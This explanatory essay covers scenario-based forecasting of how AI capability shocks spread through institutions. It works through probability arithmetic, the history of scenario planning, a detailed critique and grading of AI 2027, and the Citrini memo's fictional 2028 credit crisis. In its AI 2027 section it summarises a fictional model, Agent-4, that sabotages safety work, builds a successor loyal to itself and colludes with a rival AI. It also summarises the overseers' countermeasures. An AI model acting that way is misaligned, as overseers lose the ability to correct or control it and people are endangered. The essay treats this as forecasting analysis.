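# How AI capability shocks would propagate through institutions: scenario-based forecasting

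## What a capability shock scenario is

A capability shock is a gain in what AI systems can do that comes faster than institutions had planned for. Scenario-based forecasting is an attempt to work out how such a shock would spread from the company that built the system to employers, banks, tax offices, regulators and security services. Economists, investors, civil servants and think-tank researchers do this work, and they took their main tool, the scenario, from nuclear strategists and an oil company.

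Whether an advance in AI counts as a capability shock depends as much on what institutions had planned for as on the technology. If software can do the work of new law graduates by next spring, a law firm that signed a ten-year office lease because it expected to keep hiring a hundred of them a year will have a much bigger problem than one that foresaw the change and rented by the year.

### Scenario, forecast and branch

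Suppose a developer finishes an AI system that can do most junior legal work, including searching case law, reviewing contracts and drafting routine letters. Law firms had expected this to take at least five more years. The system's early arrival is the shock, and people can make several kinds of statements about what happens next.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and a useful one has a date and a probability. For example, a forecaster might say there is a 30% chance that large law firms will hire at least a third fewer graduates in 2029 than in 2026. In 2030, anyone can check whether hiring fell that much. A conditional forecast predicts an outcome assuming a stated condition holds. For example, if the system goes on sale by the end of 2027, the chance of that fall in hiring is 60%. If nobody sells the system by then, the conditional forecast is neither right nor wrong.

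The forecast that assumes the sale must be consistent with the overall forecast. If the sale has a 40% chance of happening, and the chance of the hiring fall is 60% with the sale and 10% without it, the overall chance of the fall is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%. The difference between 60% and 10% is not necessarily the effect of the system, because a world in which the product reaches the market early might also be one in which law firms were already short of money.

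A scenario is a description of events that could happen, with or without an estimate of their probability. For example, an AI system that drafts legal documents goes on sale in the autumn, two large law firms halve their graduate intake, applications to law schools drop, and the bar association votes on whether a qualified lawyer must read every machine draft. The vote is a branch, a point where a scenario splits depending on a decision or an uncertain event. Firms still need junior lawyers to read drafts if the rule passes, but need far fewer of them if it fails.

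Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, found a good deal of agreement about what "scenario" means, although specialists have complained for decades that there is none. To test the complaint, they extracted 405 passages from the literature, kept the 77 that were definitions, and counted the words. According to the shared definition, a scenario takes place in the future and concerns forces outside its users' control. It should be plausible and free of contradictions, though probability is not among the shared features. It has the form of a story and belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives.

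That omission causes trouble when readers mistake a scenario for a forecast, which vague wording makes easy to do. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), describes an analyst who had written that a ceasefire "could be broken within a week". He and a colleague who had helped him prepare the article believed they agreed, but when they gave numbers, the analyst said he had meant about 30% and the colleague said about 80%.

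### Capability, deployment and transformation

The date an AI ability arrives can refer to three different moments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND, calls them capability, deployment and societal transformation (language models drafted most of its text, under human direction). Capability is when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that made it. Deployment is when widely used products or workflows include the ability, though broad effects have yet to appear. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics become measurable at a significant scale.

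In the legal example, the developer's staff see the capability in the spring. Deployment comes when most large firms run their contract review through the system. Transformation begins when an effect on young lawyers appears in national statistics, which may be years later or not at all.

Much apparent disagreement about AI comes from mixing up these moments. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist and an economist may both be right even if the first expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) by 2030 and the second expects no major effect on jobs until 2045.

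The adoption lag is the time between a capability existing and organisations using it widely. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) lists obstacles to adoption: models that do well in tests but poorly in messier real settings, old computer systems, a shortage of people who can fit the new tools to them, and public trust that is slow to build. Its best example is a tax department whose fraud-detection model correctly flagged fake firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department was still slow and inconsistent in following up because it had no clear process for acting on a flag.

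AI may be adopted with shorter lags than earlier technologies. Sarma and colleagues accept that sufficiently capable systems could shorten the stages by helping with their own deployment. Legal work is an obvious candidate, since much of what delays new software at a law firm is itself junior legal work on contracts, data-protection paperwork and liability terms.

The stages also affect when institutions should act. Security agencies cannot wait for deployment, because a dangerous capability can do harm before it is widely used. Labour and education ministries usually have more time and can respond to effects they observe.

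### How the shock travels

A transmission channel is a route by which the shock reaches an institution. Six channels cover most of what forecasters discuss, and the imaginary legal system would involve all six.

Hiring is likely to change early, because a firm can cut it without dismissing anyone. For example, a firm that hired a hundred graduates this year might hire forty next year. Economists call the loss of tasks or jobs to AI "displacement", and the creation of new tasks or jobs for people, which offsets it, "reinstatement". Checking machine drafts would be an example of reinstatement. It is unclear whether checking would employ as many people as drafting did, and leaving it out of a projection amounts to assuming that it won't.

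Household spending follows income, so a graduate who expected a lawyer's salary and earns half of it rents a smaller flat and puts off buying a car. First-year lawyers are too few to affect a national economy much, so this effect matters mainly if similar systems can also do the work of junior accountants, analysts and programmers, or if people who still have jobs start saving out of fear. Clients also pay less for legal work and can spend the difference on something else, which works in the opposite direction.

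Credit depends on expected income, so it can change before actual income does. Banks lent to law students, young lawyers buying homes and the landlords of law firms, assuming that the salaries and rents would continue. Lenders who stop believing this can tighten terms before any lawyer in the city loses a job.

If income shifts from wages to profits, the labour share (the part of national income paid to workers) falls. Tax revenue falls too, because many governments tax profits more lightly than wages and have more trouble keeping profits within their borders. The finance ministry may lose this revenue just as claims for unemployment benefit rise.

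The shock forces courts and bar associations to decide who may give legal advice and who is responsible for a machine's mistake, and their decisions then speed up or slow down its other effects. Requiring a lawyer to sign each document protects junior jobs for a while, whereas letting the public use the system directly puts those jobs at risk sooner.

Security effects can begin at the capability stage, well before effects through the other channels, because they don't depend on law firms adopting the system. A system that can find the weak clause in a client's contract can also find one in a government's, and a single hostile user could overwhelm a court with plausible filings.

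Some of the delays along these routes are foreseeable. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985), who ran scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, gave the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges basin. The flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. He used the term "predetermined elements" for events that have already occurred, or almost certainly will, and whose consequences have yet to unfold. In the legal shock, one such element is that students who have just started law school will look for work in about three years, whatever the firms do in the meantime. The comparison with a flood is limited because institutions respond to a shock in ways that can change its course, and those responses are the hardest part of any projection to get right.

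### The parts of a full projection

A complete projection of a capability shock has seven parts. Many published ones lack some of them.

| Part | Content | In the legal example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting shock | What AI systems can newly do, and from when | Most junior legal work, from spring 2027 |
| Channels | The routes to each institution | Graduate hiring, then student debt |
| Lags | The time each step takes | Two years until most large firms use the system |
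| Institutional responses | What firms, banks and governments do about it | The bar association drafts a rule on human review |
| Branches | The decisions or events that split the story | The rule passes or fails |
| Stated consequences | Outcomes definite enough to check | Graduate hiring down by a third in 2029 |
| Indicators | Observable measures that show which scenario events are following | Job offers to final-year students, law-school applications |

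Scenario definitions depend heavily on thresholds. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, defined "job loss" in its AI scenario project as a rise in US unemployment of at least five percentage points over the baseline because of AI, and "quick AI uptake" as more than a billion weekly users. Readers can dispute those figures but still tell whether events have reached them, although it is harder to establish that AI caused a rise in unemployment. Sarma and colleagues propose similar indicators. If AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research, planners should revise any assumption that powerful AI is far away.

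The think tank's project also shows how easily AI scenarios can leave out effects on institutions. Its team built the scenarios from nine factors, such as automated AI research, rivalry between the United States and China, and safeguards against misuse. The team classed job loss and AI uptake as "downstream" results of the other factors and did not use them to distinguish the scenarios. That choice is reasonable for studying the course of AI development, but a bank or a finance ministry is mainly concerned with the downstream results.

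### How branches multiply

A long chain of likely steps is an unlikely chain. Take a path of five: the system goes on sale within a year, most large firms adopt it, they cut graduate hiring by a third, lenders tighten credit for law students, and the government steps in with a subsidy. Give each step a 70% chance, provided that the steps before it have happened. The probability of the whole path is

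0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, or about 17%.

Even if a forecaster gives each of the five steps a 90% chance, the whole scenario has about a 59% chance of happening, so it would fail about two times in five.

The condition "provided that the steps before it have happened" is essential because steps in a shock are rarely independent. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* gives the rule of multiplying the probabilities of the individual events, so three events at 70% each have a joint probability of slightly over 34%, and four have 24%. This is correct if the events are independent, or if each figure already takes the earlier events into account. Lenders might have only a 20% chance of tightening credit in general, but a 70% chance once graduate hiring has collapsed. Multiplying by 20% in that case would make the path look much less likely than it is.

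The same chapter notes that a scenario can be no more likely than its least likely event. Four steps at 95% and one at 20% give a probability of about 16%, nearly the same as five steps at 70%. But in the first case, nearly all the doubt is about one step, so a forecaster should concentrate on that step.

Near misses deserve a calculation too. If every step keeps its 70% chance whatever happened earlier, the chance that exactly one of the five fails is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3, or about 36%. Something close to the story, with one element wrong, is then twice as likely as the story itself. (In a real causal chain an early failure would usually drag later steps down with it, so this is only a rough guide.)

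Nobody can write out every path, since five yes-or-no steps already make 32 of them, and the nine yes-or-no factors used by the Centre for Future Generations make 512 combinations. Its team looked at the factors in pairs and triplets, removed combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. The team said it left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and no large-scale misuse follows because misuse mattered more for policy, not because such futures were unlikely. It would therefore be a mistake to give each scenario an equal share of the probability, because the scenarios were chosen partly for their relevance.

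### Why plan for an improbable path

The standard reason for officials to read the detailed story, even if it has at most a 17% chance, is that its consequences matter as well as its probability. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) treats the significance of an event as the product of the two. A path with a 5% chance and a cost of $200 billion has an expected loss of $10 billion, while one with a 60% chance and a cost of $5 billion has an expected loss of $3 billion. Friedman and Zeckhauser use the term "consequence neglect" for studying only the likelier path.

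Military planners already prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, or another attack on the scale of September 11, without first agreeing on the odds. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AI the same way, picking out scenarios that are plausible, consequential and require preparation. They add that plans for hard cases often turn out to work in easier ones. They base this on experience, which is weaker support than a measurement, but the logic is sound where different causes lead to the same outcome. For example, graduate hiring could fall by a third because of the AI system, a recession or a change in how clients pay. Each cause may be improbable even though the outcome is not, and a retraining scheme would be useful in all three cases.

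Friedman and Zeckhauser also warn of the opposite error, probability neglect, in which people focus on the size of a disaster and neglect how likely it is. A large enough imagined loss would then justify any budget, however unlikely the story. Preparation must also be able to change the outcome. A minister who knows that the chance of a banking crisis is 20% still knows little about whether a particular measure would cut it to 10%, which is why Sarma and colleagues ask forecasters for conditional questions tied to actual choices.

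### From Herman Kahn to the AI projections

The scenario method began in the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, a young defence analyst at RAND, started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, according to strategy+business. The word "scenario" came from the film industry, which had replaced it with "screenplay". In one account that Spaniol and Rowland repeat, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the word, and Kahn liked it because it emphasised making up a story more than forecasting. *The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, a think tank Kahn co-founded, already describes the essentials of the method, which are a hypothetical sequence of events and "branching points dependent upon critical choices". It also stresses that a scenario is not a predictive device.

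Shell turned the technique into a business practice. In 1965 it had introduced a computerised planning system that looked six years ahead, which was too short because its projects took longer. Wack, then at Shell's French subsidiary, knew Kahn's work and tried the technique on two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and French oil policy. Two possible outcomes for each gave four scenarios. Wack thought them nearly useless because they only combined uncertainties that everyone already recognised. His later scenarios first separated what was already bound to happen from what was still uncertain, and they helped make Shell's reputation in the 1973 oil crisis.

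The founders of scenario planning disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios, and their successors still do. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) record in *Living in the Futures* that the American school came to assign probabilities to outcomes, while a parallel French school asked what ought to happen. Shell's planners did neither and required only that a scenario be plausible. When Shell offered three scenarios, managers were tempted to take the middle one as the best guess, and from 1989 two became the norm.

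Projections of AI shocks draw on all of this and on economics. *AI 2027* is a story that ties events to dates, so it has to specify lags and decisions. The Citrini memo is a financial narrative about a fictional crisis in 2028. The Anthropic Institute used an economic model, which produces numerical results but only through the channels that the modellers wrote into the equations. Expert surveys collect probabilities, usually with much less about the mechanism. The UK government developed five scenarios for 2030 from a matrix of critical uncertainties, which are factors that are both highly influential and hard to predict. The International Monetary Fund has published macroeconomic scenarios, which follow a shock through whole economies. RAND has run crisis games, in which players take official roles and respond to an invented crisis. Of the seven methods, only the games take institutional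 responses from people who have to choose under pressure without knowing how the crisis will end.

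## AI 2027, a dated story with two endings

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a story about the next few years of AI with a date on every chapter. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from the clumsy AI assistants of mid-2025 to a system in December 2027 that beats the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings, one in which AI kills almost everyone in 2030 and one in which humans stay in control.

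### How the team wrote it

The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and repeated the process. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They also drew on about 25 tabletop war games and comments from more than 100 people. They considered everything after 2026 much less certain, and thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

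Writing period by period can make a story too fast. Suppose each of a story's five steps has a 50% chance of taking three months, a 30% chance of taking six and a 20% chance of taking twelve. A writer who picks the most likely duration each time gets a story that lasts 15 months. But the average step takes 5.7 months, so the five steps take 28.5 months on average. The chance that all five take only three months each is about 3%.

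The team had a partial safeguard because it checked the overall pace against separate forecasts. In episode 50 of the AI research podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland explained that when they started writing, the timeline was close to the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher. By publication, the team still thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

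### The 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo had already used the method in "What 2026 Looks Like", which he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It covered the next five years of AI, and he and Lifland introduced *AI 2027* as its long-delayed continuation.

The earlier scenario did well. Kokotajlo foresaw models that reason step by step in writing, developers spending more computing power on each answer, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping American controls on chip exports. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote *AI 2027* in a livelier style, listed the misses in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had expected the export controls in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he had predicted. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that he expected did not happen.

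Alexander is a co-author, so this is a friendly review. Still, two of the three misses were events that came sooner than Kokotajlo expected. The propaganda error matters more for institutions because it concerned how people would use a capability and how that would affect society. Kokotajlo was right that the models would be able to write propaganda.

### From the company to everyone else

In *AI 2027* the shock starts inside OpenBrain, a company that uses each new model to help build the next. *AI 2027* measures the speedup with a multiplier on algorithmic progress, the part of AI progress that comes from better methods. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June and about 50 in September. Overall AI progress speeds up less, because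 roughly half of it comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal speed. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 times as fast.

In February 2027, the White House learns of Agent-2 when OpenBrain shows it to officials. The model hacks nearly as well as the best humans, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. When someone suggests nationalising the company, the President's advisers from the tech industry talk him out of it, and he settles for tighter security rules. The mood in the government turns as grim as in the worst of the Cold War only in August, when AI clearly dominates AI research.

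In late 2026 the Pentagon begins buying more from OpenBrain, but its procurement process makes this slow. After China steals from OpenBrain in February 2027, military and intelligence staff join the company's security team. By August the White House has asked for a plan to attack Chinese data centres.

China's leader starts merging the country's AI research in mid-2026, which takes about a year. Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but China has only 10% of the world's AI computing power, while American companies have 70%. By August 2027, China's AI makes algorithmic research 10 times faster, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain.

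Workers feel the shock late because OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself. It has Agent-3, which codes better than any human, in March 2027, but releases only a cheaper version to the public, in July. By then, employers have nearly stopped hiring new programmers. OpenBrain's net approval is −35%, but public opinion hardly affects policy until October, when a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo warning that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against its makers.

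| Step | Lag in the story |
|---|---|
| New model to OpenBrain's own research | None |
| Agent-2 to a White House briefing | About one month |
| Briefing to a sense of emergency in the White House | Six months |
| New security contract to cleared staff at OpenBrain | Two months; ordinary Pentagon buying is slower, with no stated length |
| Agent-2 to its theft by China | About one month |
| Agent-3 to a cheaper public version | Four months |
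| Agent-5, the first model far beyond human experts, to broad job losses | Roughly half a year |
| Warning about Agent-4 to public uproar | About one month |

Most of these lags are short because few of the steps require ordinary organisations to adopt anything. OpenBrain is both developer and first customer, a thief does not have to go through procurement, and a president can change his priorities after one meeting. In the labour market, however, thousands of employers have to react, and in the story they have very little time to do so. The story leaves out lending, one of the channels through which a shock could spread fastest.

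### The vote

After the leak, the White House and OpenBrain set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. It has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. The evidence against the model is suggestive. For example, it does better on some safety tasks when researchers add random noise to the model, as if it had been using its intelligence to sabotage the work. But the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is just two months behind.

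In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. The successor becomes a trusted adviser to most of the American government, then strikes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. The AI that results from that deal releases biological weapons in mid-2030.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate, questions them separately, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts the model down. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result. To restore it, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry, to close the projects of the five next-largest American AI companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%.

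In AI 2027, the fate of humanity depends on whether two committee members change sides. AI 2027 explains the slowdown vote by public pressure and the members' fear of the model, but both are also present in the race ending. The two versions are identical until the vote, so an observer inside the story would have no advance indicator of the result.

The two endings also differ in how likely the team considered them. The team wrote the race ending first, as the course that seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending as the course they thought most likely to leave humans in control from the same starting point.

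### The entries up to late 2026

The capability predictions have held up fairly well. *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents in mid-2025 would be impressive in demonstrations, unreliable in practice and not widely used, which was roughly right. The chapter for early 2026 is titled "Coding Automation", a title the team called very on-point in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026).

How much AI speeds up AI research is harder to judge. In the story, AI makes research about 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled the speed of coding alone, and the gain for research as a whole is smaller because experiments are still limited by computing power. The companies have since made stronger claims. *2027*, a personal newsletter by therandomarchivist, collects several from the autumn, including Google co-founder Sergey Brin's remark that his company was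 "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI). Such remarks are weak evidence of the size of the speedup, because a company raising money for data centres has reasons to make them.

The institutional entries have done worse.

The chapter for mid-2026 is called "China Wakes Up", but in August the team judged that this had not happened, since there was no sign that Beijing had merged its AI companies or made computing power a top priority. The chapter's technical details were more accurate. The story has China six months behind, and the team cited an estimate of about four months.

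**Jobs.** By late 2026 in the story, AI "has started to take jobs, but has also created new ones", and the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil. The first claim is too vague to be proved wrong, and "turmoil" has no threshold. Concern about jobs has spread. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reported in July that more than 200 economists and prominent AI figures had called for action on economic and social disruption, and that Daron Acemoglu, an economist known for doubting AI's productivity gains, thought a 10% displacement of jobs within a decade was likely. But his forecast covers the next ten years, so it doesn't test the story's claims about 2026.

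**Share prices.** In *AI 2027*, the stock market rises 30% in 2026, which can be checked in January. The story includes no crash, and the market is still in a historic boom in August 2027. According to thezvi's AI newsletter (*AI #196*), the real market fell so far in November 2026 that President Trump intervened to reinstate the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Even if the market ends the year up about 30%, the story has missed that episode.

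AI 2027 has 10,000 people marching against AI in Washington. The team's gradings don't cover the march, but they do use a survey to track how important the public considers AI. In August this was the team's biggest error, because the survey showed no movement. The team suspected that it had picked a poor measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but forecasters usually find fault with a measure after it has gone against them.

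**Government.** In the story's late 2026, the government is mainly a customer, and the Pentagon "quietly" increases its contracts, which an outsider can hardly check. Officials have been more active in public than the story suggests. A member of the AI Futures Project testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, and in early December thezvi's *AI #197* described a joint statement on cryptography and cybersecurity by three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency.

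The companies have also acted differently than in the story, where the trailing companies ask for regulation in July 2027 because they are losing. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes leading AI executives and researchers asking governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone ten months earlier. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing forward at all costs "absurd". The companies also face heavy pressure not to slow down, since roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Still, the leading companies wanted to slow down well before any Oversight Committee existed.

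### The team's own grades

The AI Futures Project first graded its predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). It concluded that progress on quantitative measures was roughly 65% as fast as in the story, and that most qualitative predictions were on pace.

The percentage measures speed. For each numerical prediction, the team estimated a multiplier, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the story and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. In the story it reached $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. In reality it took about six months, until October, which is about a third of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* also predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue exceeded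 the prediction, reaching about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

The team then sorted the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the kind of average. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred to average the categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and it did not want those to dominate. That's a sensible reason, but the choice changes the result substantially.

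The team used the speed to revise the story's dates. In the story, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the speed, 0.65, gives about 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

In the August 2026 update, the team raised its estimate to roughly 70–90%, and Kokotajlo worked with about 75%. Some of that rise may be real acceleration, but the February and August figures are not directly comparable. By August the team had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old. The dropped benchmarks include SWE-bench Verified, which had one of the worst results in the first grading.

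The lowest score, 17%, was for uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to the people who develop it. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, discussed this score in a critique of the 65% figure. One of the *AI 2027* authors replied that the score was low mainly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting point. After *AI 2027* appeared, the research organisation METR published a randomised trial in which programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. The team lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, and its estimate for the end of that year was then about the same as the story's original starting point. The author added that revenue had moved further ahead of the predictions since the grading.

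Using a single speed also assumes that real events will follow the same course as the story. A multiplier can't express the possibility that an event such as "China Wakes Up" never occurs. The team also can't grade its central claim, that models trained in this way will secretly work against their makers. As a reader commented under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, nobody can score a statement that a model was aligned, meaning it had the goals its makers intended, until something goes badly wrong.

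Outsiders have checked parts of the story. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a post from that autumn, found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, but noted that these were the easiest ones. Other forecasters made errors similar to the team's. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two.

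On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published its latest update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In February, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had been 2029 and Lifland's had been in the early 2030s. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Forecasts that move by years within nine months are an unreliable basis for a plan tied to specific dates, whichever version turns out right.

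### What the critics say

The timelines model, which produced the date for the superhuman coder, has drawn a lot of criticism. It relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That horizon had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The team assumed that the doublings would keep getting faster, so that by March 2027 AI would complete tasks that take a person years. Small changes to that assumption move the date a lot. The graph published with the story also contained an error, which the team corrected in December 2025.

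The team has conceded much of this. In August 2026 it wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to full automation, and it added two other methods, one of them based on uplift. In the simple version of the uplift method, the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 when coding is fully automated. The speed-up minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation of coding in spring 2028. But Kokotajlo also treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible speed-up today. Growing from 0.04 to 19 takes almost nine doublings, which moves the date to 2030. The new method is easier to understand than the old one, but it depends just as heavily on a number that nobody has measured well.

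Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave nearly the same answer. According to a footnote in the same update, the team may have subconsciously chosen its inputs to confirm what it already believed.

Another complaint is that people read one story as the prediction. The psychologist Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian article based on reporting in *The Guardian*. The Romanian article's headline said Kokotajlo had changed his mind. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that such articles contained substantial errors. The team had already added a note to the story explaining that 2027 was its most likely year, not its median. Lifland also argues more broadly that a vague forecast is more likely to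 be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to argue about. One critic responded with a specific prediction in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), that AI would still not be meaningfully self-improving by the end of 2027.

The defence is right that detail is valuable, but readers had good reason to treat *AI 2027* as a forecast. The team put a year in the title, called the story its best guess and named predictive accuracy as its goal. Vice President JD Vance was one of those readers, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

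The most important objection concerning institutions is that they resist so little in the story. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, told *The Guardian* that enormous inertia in the real world would delay complete social change. Some economists go further and expect AI to spread as slowly as earlier technologies did. One possible reply is that *AI 2027* needs little social change before the crucial vote, because the explosive AI progress happens inside one company. This addresses Murray's point about adoption, but not the objection that bodies able to stop the company would resist more. In the story, Congress sends subpoenas and, in the slowdown ending, approves some payments for displaced workers. America's allies hold summits. When the President closes five of the country's largest AI projects, a margin note explains that this is possible because their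 leaders cooperate and, for example, don't sue.

The team's forecasts have since moved further from the question of how institutions would respond. In August 2026 the team announced that its forecasts would apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it down. The team thinks this is more informative than guessing how strong a slowdown might be, and for a model of AI research it probably is. The team itself prefers slower development. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open and spreading power across more companies and countries.

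## The Citrini memo, a fictional account of a 2028 crisis

Lending is central to Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), whereas *AI 2027*, published ten months earlier, leaves it out. The piece was published on 22 February 2026 and is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. Citrini Research, which James van Geelen founded in 2023, is an investment newsletter that sells analysis of the economy and markets. Alap Shah, a technology investor who co-wrote the memo, supplied the idea. The memo is labelled "a scenario, not a prediction" and gives no probabilities.

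In the memo, US unemployment is 10.2% in June 2028, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. The crisis in the story happens because AI systems work as well as investors had hoped.

### From a software discount to a mortgage problem

The story starts with coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own. By mid-2026 a competent developer can use one to copy the main functions of a business software product in weeks. Customers can get lower prices just by threatening to switch to a copy. One procurement manager in the memo gets a 30% discount by telling his supplier that he has been talking to OpenAI about a replacement.

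Software companies also shrink when their clients do. Many charge per user, so a client that lays off 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licences. In the memo, growth in new contracts at ServiceNow, which sells workflow software, slows from 23% to 14% in October 2026. ServiceNow cuts its staff by 15% and spends the savings on AI. Other companies with many office workers do the same.

In the memo, the dismissed workers live off savings for two or three quarters, so the damage appears late in official data. Citrini's example is a product manager who earned $180,000 at Salesforce and now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. Newcomers like her push down other drivers' pay. People who still have jobs save more in case they are dismissed too.

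In the Citrini memo, white-collar workers hold half of American jobs and account for about three-quarters of discretionary spending, and a 2% fall in white-collar jobs cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%. If the workers who lost their jobs were typical and stopped all discretionary spending, the direct effect would be only 1.5% (2% × 0.75). At least half of the fall in spending must therefore come from people who still have jobs but spend less out of fear, or from the best-paid workers losing their jobs first.

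Meanwhile, consumers' AI agents start comparing prices, which hurts companies that profit from customers' inertia, such as insurers, travel sites and delivery apps. The typical commission for a home buyer's estate agent falls from 2.5–3% to under 1% in big cities. The AI agents also avoid card fees of 2–3% by paying in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar.

By the second quarter of 2027 the economy is in recession, and the crisis spreads to private credit, lending by investment funds rather than banks. These funds have grown to over $2.5 trillion and lent heavily to software companies that private-equity firms bought expecting subscribers to keep renewing. In September 2027 Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, breaks the terms of its $5 billion loan.

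The funds should be able to absorb such losses, because their investors have committed money for years and can't suddenly withdraw it. But some of that money belongs to life insurers that the fund managers had bought as a steady source of cash. Regulators respond to the defaults by requiring insurers to hold more capital against these loans. The insurers then have to raise money or sell assets in a market that is already seizing up, and shares crash in November 2027.

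Mortgages are the last to be affected. The borrowers had excellent credit scores and paid 20% deposits, but their lenders assumed that their salaries would continue. By June 2028, house prices in San Francisco are 11% lower than a year earlier and more borrowers are paying late, though there is no full mortgage crisis yet. If one comes, Citrini expects the total fall in share prices to approach 57%.

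By then, federal revenue is 12% below official projections, because most of it comes from taxes on people's pay and the labour share has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years. The administration is considering direct payments to displaced workers, partly funded by a tax on AI computing, but the parties are still arguing when the memo ends.

As a projection, the memo is strong on how the crisis spreads, how long each effect takes to appear and which consequences can be checked, but it doesn't consider alternative paths. Almost every company, lender and regulator in it reacts in a way that makes matters worse, and the government hardly reacts at all.

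### How large the loop gets

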